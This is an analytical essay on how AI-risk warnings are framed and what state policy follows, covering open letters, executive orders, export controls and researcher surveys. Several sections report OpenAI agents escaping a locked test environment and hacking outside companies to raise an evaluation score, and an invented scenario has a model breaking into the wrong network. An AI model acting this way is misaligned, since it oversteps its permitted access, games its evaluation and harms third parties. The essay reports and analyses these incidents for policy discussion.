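# How Warnings About AI Risk Are Framed and What Policy Follows From Them

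## What counts as an AI risk warning, and what counts as state power

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm, made to change what people or governments do. Such warnings predate today's AI systems, but they multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Computer scientists, company executives, legislators and campaigners have all issued them. The harms they describe range from economic upheaval to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The risk of either of the last two is called existential risk.

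People disagree about how these warnings affect government, and some think they influence policy too much. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that extremely negative framing can push policymakers to adopt strict rules that discourage or stop useful innovation. They accept that AI poses real threats but object to a style of argument they call threat inflation, and to the policy they expect from it. Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, draws on the Covid years to argue that authorities rarely give up extraordinary powers they have claimed in the name of safety. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, also think the catastrophic narrative already shapes policy, but they worry that it draws regulators away from the harms AI does today.

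By contrast, many of the people who give the warnings think governments are doing too little. In May 2024, three days after the EU's member governments approved the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published a paper with colleagues in *Science*. According to the magazine New Humanist, they welcomed the Act but complained that regulation worldwide was often voluntary, geographically limited and without provisions on military systems. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators who had already got AI safety laws through their own legislatures also wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than government currently acts.

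Both complaints could be true. A government might do nothing about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) while gaining a good deal of leverage over the companies that sell chatbots. So the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a warning and what counts as state power.

### Warnings and frames

AI risk warnings can be about more than extinction. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed "We Must Act Now", a statement about an economic transformation that could exceed the Industrial Revolution in scale, according to the law firm CMS (2026). A warning can also come from one person or many. Over 50,000 people had endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. Jacob Coxon posted a warning on his own when he resigned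 from the AI company Anthropic, and it reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

Disclosing an incident does not by itself count as a warning. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was reporting a harm without making a request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", which does count as a warning. Some cases are borderline. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding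 and exploiting security flaws. This was probably both a product decision and a warning, and officials in Washington reacted to it as both.

Every warning also frames its subject. The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them prominent in order to promote a particular interpretation. He listed four functions of frames: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American news identified certain foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a text may omit some of them.

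The state legislators' statement of September 2026 does all four in a single page. The problem is AI agents that cheat on tests and hack real companies, which puts essential systems at risk. The cause is a race among the labs to build capable systems before anyone has solved safety. The moral judgment is that the labs have a responsibility to take extraordinary action. The remedy is a framework for pacing development, which the labs would negotiate jointly and outside parties could verify. This remedy is slightly surprising because the five lawmakers, despite their urgency, chiefly asked companies to restrain one another instead of asking for more law. They added that this would not replace government action.

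Frames also work by omission, and one of Entman's examples bears directly on state power. Political scientists had found that most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. In a better-known experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described that same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

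AI warnings are unlikely to produce swings of that size. Kahneman and Tversky reworded identical options, whereas people giving rival accounts of AI select different facts and often disagree about them, and the public hears more than one account. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since readers already have settled ideas.

The table lists the main warnings from 2023 on.

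| Date | Warning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems | Bareis and colleagues |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Bareis and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call in *Science* for governance that matches the size of the risks | New Humanist |
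| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence | Center for AI Safety |
| July 13, 2026 | Economists, researchers and executives publish "We Must Act Now" | CMS |
| July 28, 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | thezvi |
| September 3, 2026 | Five state legislators call on the labs to agree on a pacing framework | Bores and colleagues |
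| September 8, 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning | ETV Bharat |

### Five levels of state authority

State authority is the legal power to require information, set conditions, forbid, command or punish. State authority over AI can be divided into five levels.

1. Advice and voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden White House secured promises from leading developers to test their systems before release. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* treats President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 as a continuation of that approach. Strictly speaking this level is influence without authority, because no law punishes a company that declines.
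2. Duties to disclose. California's frontier AI law of 2025 obliges the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.)
3. Mandatory tests or licenses. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made safety testing compulsory for certain models.
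4. Prohibitions. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had standards in place, as ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* reported.
5. Emergency command or public ownership. President Truman's seizure of the American steel mills in 1952 is the classic case, and the Supreme Court undid it within two months. For AI, the nearest thing is a proposal: the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

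The order of the levels is only a rough guide to how much a measure burdens anyone. A narrow ban on something nobody can yet build may burden a company less than a broad testing duty. It can also be hard to tell whether a measure called "voluntary" really is. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says developers may give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August and still had not published it in September. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can hardly judge how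 free a company is to refuse them.

### Old powers and new ones, and the state as a customer

Ten days after Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

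Congress had passed no AI licensing law, and the president had just said he did not intend his order to create a licensing requirement. But for those weeks, a company could not sell its best product to anyone abroad until officials were satisfied. It is sensible to record separately whether government gained a new power and whether it began to use an existing power on AI. Counting only new statutes would miss episodes like this one, while treating every use of an old statute as growth of the state would overstate that growth.

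A person can oppose every new AI agency and still want the state to use a good deal of power. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with AI's dangers, and cites both Trump and Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, in support. In her post, as Lind quotes it, Khan demands action, writing that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products, and that new efforts can proceed at the same time.

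Governments also buy and build AI for themselves, which should be counted separately. In the June order, Trump told agencies to expand AI-enabled defensive tools, widen access to frontier models where appropriate, and hire more cybersecurity specialists. These measures make the state more capable without restricting developers. Governments can also use their buying power to hurt a company, and a tally of AI regulations would miss this. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

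### From a warning to a lasting measure

A warning usually has to get through several steps to enlarge the state. People hear the warning, believe it, and come to think the issue is important compared with others, such as prices or health care. This relative importance is called salience. Legislators then take notice, hold hearings and draft bills. A legislature or an executive adopts a measure, and the measure stays in force after the alarm fades. The last step matters most to those who think crises enlarge government permanently.

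Evidence about one step is easy to mistake for evidence about the next. The polling firm YouGov found that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023. This is a change in belief, but it doesn't show that any of those people would base their vote on the issue, since a person can rank the causes of extinction without giving extinction much thought.

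A little arithmetic shows why one strong link settles so little. Write p₁ to p₅ for the chance that each of the five steps after the warning happens, given that the earlier ones have. The chance that a warning ends in a lasting measure by this route is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If four of the steps succeed 80 percent of the time and the fifth 5 percent of the time, the product is about 2 percent. An experiment that showed a perfect effect on belief would raise it to about 2.6 percent. (The numbers are invented; nobody has measured all five.)

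The sum leaves out cases where officials react to a warning that the public ignored. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026) reports that Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview set off alarm in Washington before the June order, and nothing in that account depends on voters. So a warning may have affected policy even if opinion polls did not change.

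### When a measure follows a warning

Timing is poor evidence that a warning caused a measure, though it is the evidence usually offered. On July 21, 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. A week later employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to support tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. On August 4 Congressman Josh Gottheimer called for clear, mandatory rules, citing both the letter and the hacking incidents (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The break-in had also alarmed people inside the labs, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such an event can prompt both warnings and demands for regulation, so the two would appear together even if no legislator had read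 the letter.

Some policy measures predate the warnings they appear to answer. On September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence. The bill can look like a response to Coxon's warning because Sanders endorsed the warning the day after it appeared and said he would soon introduce the bill. Similarly, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before the open letters of 2023. Government activity can also influence a warning. "Pacing the Frontier" describes its request as building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases, so government activity was part of what the signers were responding to (text reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

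Bareis and colleagues are too quick to say that the narrative of catastrophic AI is materializing in policy decisions. They point out that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning almost word for word in September 2023, and that the Commission later appointed Bengio to help lead work on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. These facts show that Brussels listened to the people giving the warnings, but not that they changed the wording of any policy.

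Better evidence would be a draft that changed after a warning, or an official's account of what changed their mind. The June order did change between drafts, but because of a competing concern. An earlier version gave the government up to 90 days with new models. Trump put off signing it, citing competition with China, and the final text allowed up to 30 days. The warnings may still have contributed to the order's existence.

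SB 1047 is the legal text most directly connected to a warning. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the following year he signed a disclosure law from the same senator, Scott Wiener, instead.

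## How the warnings are worded

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long and does not call for a law, although the organization later helped draft SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published two months before the statement, called for new regulators, liability for harm and, if the labs would not stop training stronger models, a government moratorium. Some people signed both.

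The table compares these two texts with two later ones, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) and "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026). It uses the functions Entman listed and adds who is supposed to act.

| Text | Harm | Cause | Moral claim | Remedy | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilization | A race among the labs | Unelected tech leaders must not decide this | Six-month pause, then audits and new regulators | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse |
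| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | AI | Only the word "should" | Make the risk a global priority | Nobody named |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | From economic obsolescence to extinction | Companies' goal of building superintelligence | Scientists and the public should agree first | Prohibition | Nobody named |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI progress outruns human understanding and control | Competition among companies and countries | Almost none | Tools for slowing AI research | The U.S. government |

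### Harm and blame

The pause letter presents its harms as questions, which range from propaganda to nonhuman minds that might "replace us". Someone worried about fake news could therefore sign it alongside someone worried about human survival. The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction". Extinction is the only harm in the Center for AI Safety's statement. According to the preamble, the organizers focused on it because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organizers wanted them to see how many experts shared that concern.

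The 2025 statement is more unusual because the harms appear only in a paragraph of context above it, and the 30 words that people endorse don't mention any.

The texts also differ in whom they blame. The pause letter accuses the labs of an "out-of-control race". The Future of Life Institute announced the 2025 statement in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which criticized companies for pursuing potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", also describes a race, but it blames no one because it treats the race as a pressure that no company or country can safely resist alone. The extinction statement names no culprit either. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which they could hardly have done if it had accused them.

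The complaint about consent could justify state authority even to someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero, because that person can still think that a few companies should not remake society without asking. Good safety tests would weaken the argument from danger but not the argument from consent. Under the 2025 statement, a ban could therefore remain after the scientists stopped worrying, because the public would also have to agree to lift it.

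### What the signers ask for

Of the four texts, the pause letter asks the most of government. Besides the six-month pause it is remembered for, which the signers wanted labs to observe publicly and verifiably, it calls for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits and certification, liability, and public money for safety research. These measures cover the first three levels of state authority, from voluntary commitments to mandatory tests, with a prohibition as a fallback.

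The letter draws the line at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a model OpenAI had released that same month, and includes no test of whether a system is dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, points out that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such tests. The letter also gives no plan for what should happen after the six-month pause if nobody has written the safety protocols by then.

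The prohibition in the 2025 statement has no end date and would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signers do not say who would judge either condition, or which government would impose the ban. They also define superintelligence by what it can do, so a developer may not know whether a system fits the definition until the system exists. A workable law would probably need a proxy, such as the computing power used in training, which would also cover systems that are not superintelligent. For anyone worried about lasting state power, the most important feature is the missing end date, because unlike a six-month pause, the ban would remain in force until somebody lifted it.

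"Pacing the Frontier" is much more modest. Its signers requested an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" that would slow automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the letter and credits its success to a few drafting choices. It separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, it uses "pace" where earlier campaigners said "pause", and it does not spell out the existential risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, called the result soft-pedaling. He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was doing double duty: a reader would think of models that break out of test environments,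 while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. In his version, society may need the option to stop before automated AI research runs out of control. thezvi agreed that this was the better sentence, but thought "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

If that is right, the vagueness attracted signatures but left the request unclear, and the signers' comments support this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, would start with stronger domestic transparency rules. Supporters of the same sentence therefore range from level 2 to level 4, and a government that wanted to grant their request would have to choose between these policies.

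Others have begun to supply the missing details. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance. In the same recommendations, it urges Congress to make sure that companies can build data centers in America, which suggests that the letter is far from a demand to halt the industry.

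### Comparisons and the remedies that come with them

Comparing AI to another risk is an easy way to suggest a remedy, because the audience already knows how governments responded to that risk. The extinction statement proposes no policy, but it lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Comparing AI risk to pandemics suggests preparing for it with surveillance, stockpiles and response plans. Governments prepare this way because new diseases will arrive whether or not anybody wants them. Nobody has to build superintelligence, so preparing for its arrival treats as inevitable something that supporters of a ban think can be prevented. Since 2020 the word "pandemic" has also brought lockdowns to mind, and Lind and Bate both base their objections to AI alarm on Covid.

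Comparing AI risk to nuclear war suggests treaties and inspection. Nuclear inspection is feasible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but ordinary businesses use the same chips, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Inspecting AI may become easier. thezvi reports a finding from MIRI's research that an outsider can reproduce a model's internal computations bit for bit if the operator reports enough information. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of the work to check that the chips did what their owner declared.

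People who use the nuclear comparison seldom mention that the United States put atomic energy under state control before there were any nuclear treaties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of the country's fissile material. If the comparison holds, it supports level 5 as much as it supports a treaty.

Comparing AI to medicines suggests requiring approval before sale. None of the four texts mentions medicines, but the pause letter follows the same logic when it says that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its risks will be manageable. It also asks for systems that are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is stricter than drug regulation, because drug regulators weigh benefits against risks and approve many medicines with known dangers.

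The comparison with drug approval fails in two ways. First, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an internal test in July 2026, so a rule about sales would have come too late to prevent it. Second, a drug trial works because a molecule acts in the clinic much as it did in the trial. By contrast, one signer of "Pacing the Frontier", a Google DeepMind employee who posts as Xerxes, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

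The Future of Life Institute's letter uses different precedents to show that society has paused dangerous technologies before. A footnote cites human cloning, changes to the human germline (edits that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous), and eugenics. These precedents are weaker than they look. The U.S. government paused some gain-of-function work in 2014 by withholding its own grants, but the leading AI labs are privately funded. The norm against germline editing did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from announcing the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Eugenics is the strangest choice, since governments ran many of the programs, and ending them took power away from the state.

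### Competing frames

Warnings about extinction compete with other warnings about AI, including those about harms it already causes, such as discrimination or leaks of private data. These harms have identifiable victims, who can sometimes sue under existing laws. They also get more news coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common category, and existential risks came fifth out of six, ahead only of environmental ones. This is some evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction has crowded out present harms in the news, but it doesn't settle whether that has happened among regulators, as Bareis and colleagues feared.

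Another frame is economic gain. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (R Street Institute, *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*). In Entman's terms, the problem is lost growth, the cause is the regulator, and the remedy is less state authority. Economic arguments can also support warnings about AI. In *AI's Economic Reckoning*, Guggenheim (2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted skeptic about AI's effect on productivity, as calling 10 percent job displacement within a decade likely. That warning leads more naturally to help for workers than to limits on models.

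The warnings also differ on the race with China. The four statements mostly treat racing as the cause of the danger. In the competing frame, the danger is losing, and the remedy is to speed up and keep rivals from catching up. The language of national security strengthens this second frame. The same person can hold both views. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of authoritarian governments building stronger AI than America's, and had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the copying of a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. That came shortly before "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei signed. The two views are compatible if the United States and China slow down together, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries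 moving apart in the same weeks that the United Nations convened all 193 member states to discuss AI.

### How the frames fared with American officials

The best measurement of the contest between AI frames in Washington uses data from 2017 through 2019, before ChatGPT. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 4.9 million tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He searched them for keywords belonging to three frames: innovation (growth and jobs), competition (mainly with China) and ethics (bias, rights, transparency, safety). A tweet or article could count toward more than one frame.

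In Congress, the share of AI tweets about ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, overtaking the share about innovation. The share about competition rose from about zero to a quarter. Among the public, the ethics share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

Schiff also asked whether public attention predicted attention in Congress. In simplified form, his main model was

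Cₜ = α + βPₜ + ηₜ

where Cₜ is the number of congressional tweets in week t, Pₜ is the number of public tweets, and β is the effect of interest. The term ηₜ is the part that public tweets do not explain. Because attention drifts from week to week, Schiff let this term carry over from one week to the next, so that a shared upward trend would not pass for influence. The table gives the change in Congress's weekly tweets that went with a rise of one standard deviation in the public's.

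| Frame | Extra tweets per week | Usual number | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A second model, which included the newspaper and looked for effects over the following two weeks, produced much the same pattern. Schiff concluded that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but had no special influence on ethics.

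The finding about ethics is less certain than it sounds. The estimated effect is 13 percent, which is not small, and it rests on about two congressional tweets a week. It is not statistically significant, but it may still exist, and these figures do not show that it differs from the effect for innovation. Schiff cautions that outside events could have influenced both sides at once. Tweeting is also very different from voting, and his ethics frame was not about extinction.

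Official documents from roughly the same period look less balanced than the tweets. Schiff reviewed 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 in *Looking through a policy window* and found that economic and geopolitical problems got far more attention than social and ethical ones. Where officials did mention ethics, they often proposed nothing specific.

Most state government reports on AI came out after the warnings of 2023. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed all 18 reports that official state AI committees had published. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed AI's benefits in each of nine sectors, and did the same for risks. Benefits in government services scored 30 of 36 possible points, while risks scored 21. No state mentioned any risk in agriculture.

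They also compared the reports with a repository of 65 documents that catalog AI risks. Of those documents, 48 percent discuss AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but none of the state reports does. About one in six state reports mentions cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 percent of the documents. The comparison is a little unfair because documents written to catalog risks will naturally list more of them, but that hardly explains why no state report discusses conflicting goals.

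The committees instead presented a future with AI as unavoidable. New Jersey's warned that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". Illinois's compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts's compared AI to the space race. Such comparisons also imply policies. Comparing AI to electricity suggests that a state should extend access to it, and comparing it to the space race suggests that a state should spend money to win. The committees mostly recommended education, risk assessments and human oversight, and quite often the creation of more committees. Migineishvili and colleagues found hardly any discussion of slowing or rejecting AI. But a committee's framing does not bind a legislature. California produced one of the 18 reports in 2023 and passed its frontier AI law two years later.

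### One risk in three frames

Suppose that hospitals hire a new AI model to probe their own networks for weaknesses, and that in 1 of every 1,000 test runs it breaks into somebody else's network instead. The case is invented. Here are three ways to report it without changing a fact:

- A company plans to sell hospitals a tool that attacks the wrong target once in a thousand uses. Patients could pay for that fault, and nobody should sell the tool until independent testers have passed it.
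- A new tool finds holes in hospital networks that human experts miss, and goes astray once in a thousand uses. Hospitals that have to wait for it will stay open to criminals. The developer should publish the error rate and let them choose.
- A machine exceeded its orders, and its makers cannot say why. They are already training a stronger one. No company has the right to run that experiment on everybody, and governments should forbid it until someone can explain the fault.

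The product-safety version suggests a mandatory test (level 3), on the premise that testing can catch the fault. The version about economic gain suggests a duty to disclose (level 2), on the premise that delay does more harm than the fault. The version about loss of control suggests a prohibition (level 4), on the premise that the fault will get worse as models get stronger. The facts alone do not establish these premises, and people who disagree about the remedy mostly disagree about them.

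The premise about testing is the easiest to examine. If every run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 1,000 runs and 95 percent for 3,000, so a regulator who ran enough tests would very probably find the fault. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it will in the hospital, and Xerxes says nobody can yet check that. Someone who fears loss of control but doubts that any government could enforce a ban might ask for the means of enforcement first. "Pacing the Frontier" makes a similar request.

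## Experts, insiders and companies as messengers

Few people can check whether an AI model will behave in a hospital the way it behaved in a test, so most have to decide whom to believe. A messenger can make a warning more convincing in three ways. An expert knows things the audience doesn't, a long list of signatures suggests that experts agree, and someone who resigns or gives up shares in order to speak makes a sacrifice that few people would make for a lie. These reasons support different conclusions. A sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong, so it doesn't show that the warning is correct.

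### What a resignation shows

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For a listener who is unsure whether a speaker means it,

odds after = odds before × (chance that a sincere person would do this ÷ chance that an insincere person would)

Signing an open letter takes little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of an employee's sincerity than resigning and giving up a fortune. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of sincere employees and a quarter of insincere ones would sign. A signature then raises the odds that an employee is sincere from even to 2 to 1. If 5 percent of the sincere and 0.1 percent of the insincere would resign and give up a fortune, a resignation raises the odds from even to 50 to 1. Staying in the job is almost no evidence either way, because 95 percent of sincere employees stay too.

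The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) lists several people who took such a risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares after the press reported it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

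None of this shows whether Kokotajlo is right to put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Resignations also tend to come from people with extreme views. In a large company, somebody will be far more worried than the rest, and that person is the most likely to leave.

Evan Hubinger may be a better guide to what people inside Anthropic think, because he stayed. He leads the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026) reported that he wrote in response to Coxon that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, and added that today's models pose little threat. The warning was awkward for him to give because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

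People who share the fear of AI risk disagree about whether employees should quit AI companies. Alexander opposes a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He thinks that without a global pause, survival will depend on companies whose staff take alignment seriously, and that the strategy would remove those people. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Quitting this way clearly does draw attention, given how widely Coxon's posts spread, but that doesn't address Alexander's worry about who would remain at the companies.

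### Whether AI researchers form an epistemic community

Governments often rely on experts when they don't understand a problem. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of this in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging which claims are valid, and a policy project. Haas had studied the cleanup of the Mediterranean, where ecologists won over governments that were often hostile to one another. Some of the ecologists took posts in the ministries that wrote the rules.

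Haas thought expert communities gain influence when officials are uncertain, and many officials are uncertain about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Fifty-two percent of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent felt adequately informed. State and federal legislators have more staff and may feel more confident.

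It is harder to show that AI researchers share what Haas's communities share. The best evidence comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. For the newest, published in September 2026, her team emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analyzed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results in detail. The table compares them with the previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

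| Question | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (median) | 5% | 10% |
| The same (mean) | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Share who would be most optimistic if AI developed much more slowly | 5% | 9% |

Fifty-one percent of the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. They answered in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Alexander guesses the numbers would be higher now, which seems likely.

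The low response rate is a bigger problem than the date. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and they may have been more worried than the rest. Among those who replied, 51 percent gave a figure of 10 percent or more. If only 15 percent of the others would have done so, the share for everyone invited would be about 19 percent (0.10 × 51 + 0.90 × 15). It would then be badly wrong to say "half of AI researchers", though one in five would still be a lot of people to think this about their own field.

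The survey questions may also steer respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many questions in the previous round were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Grace defended the series in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that people underrated its methods because of misunderstandings.

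Researchers respond very differently to an open-ended question. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about deepfakes. Grace's respondents answered in roughly this way, with 83 percent reporting substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

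On this evidence, AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community. They have no common policy project. When Grace's team asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. They also disagree about causes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that some saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because reading about the ideas makes people worry, or because people who find the subject implausible don't read about it.

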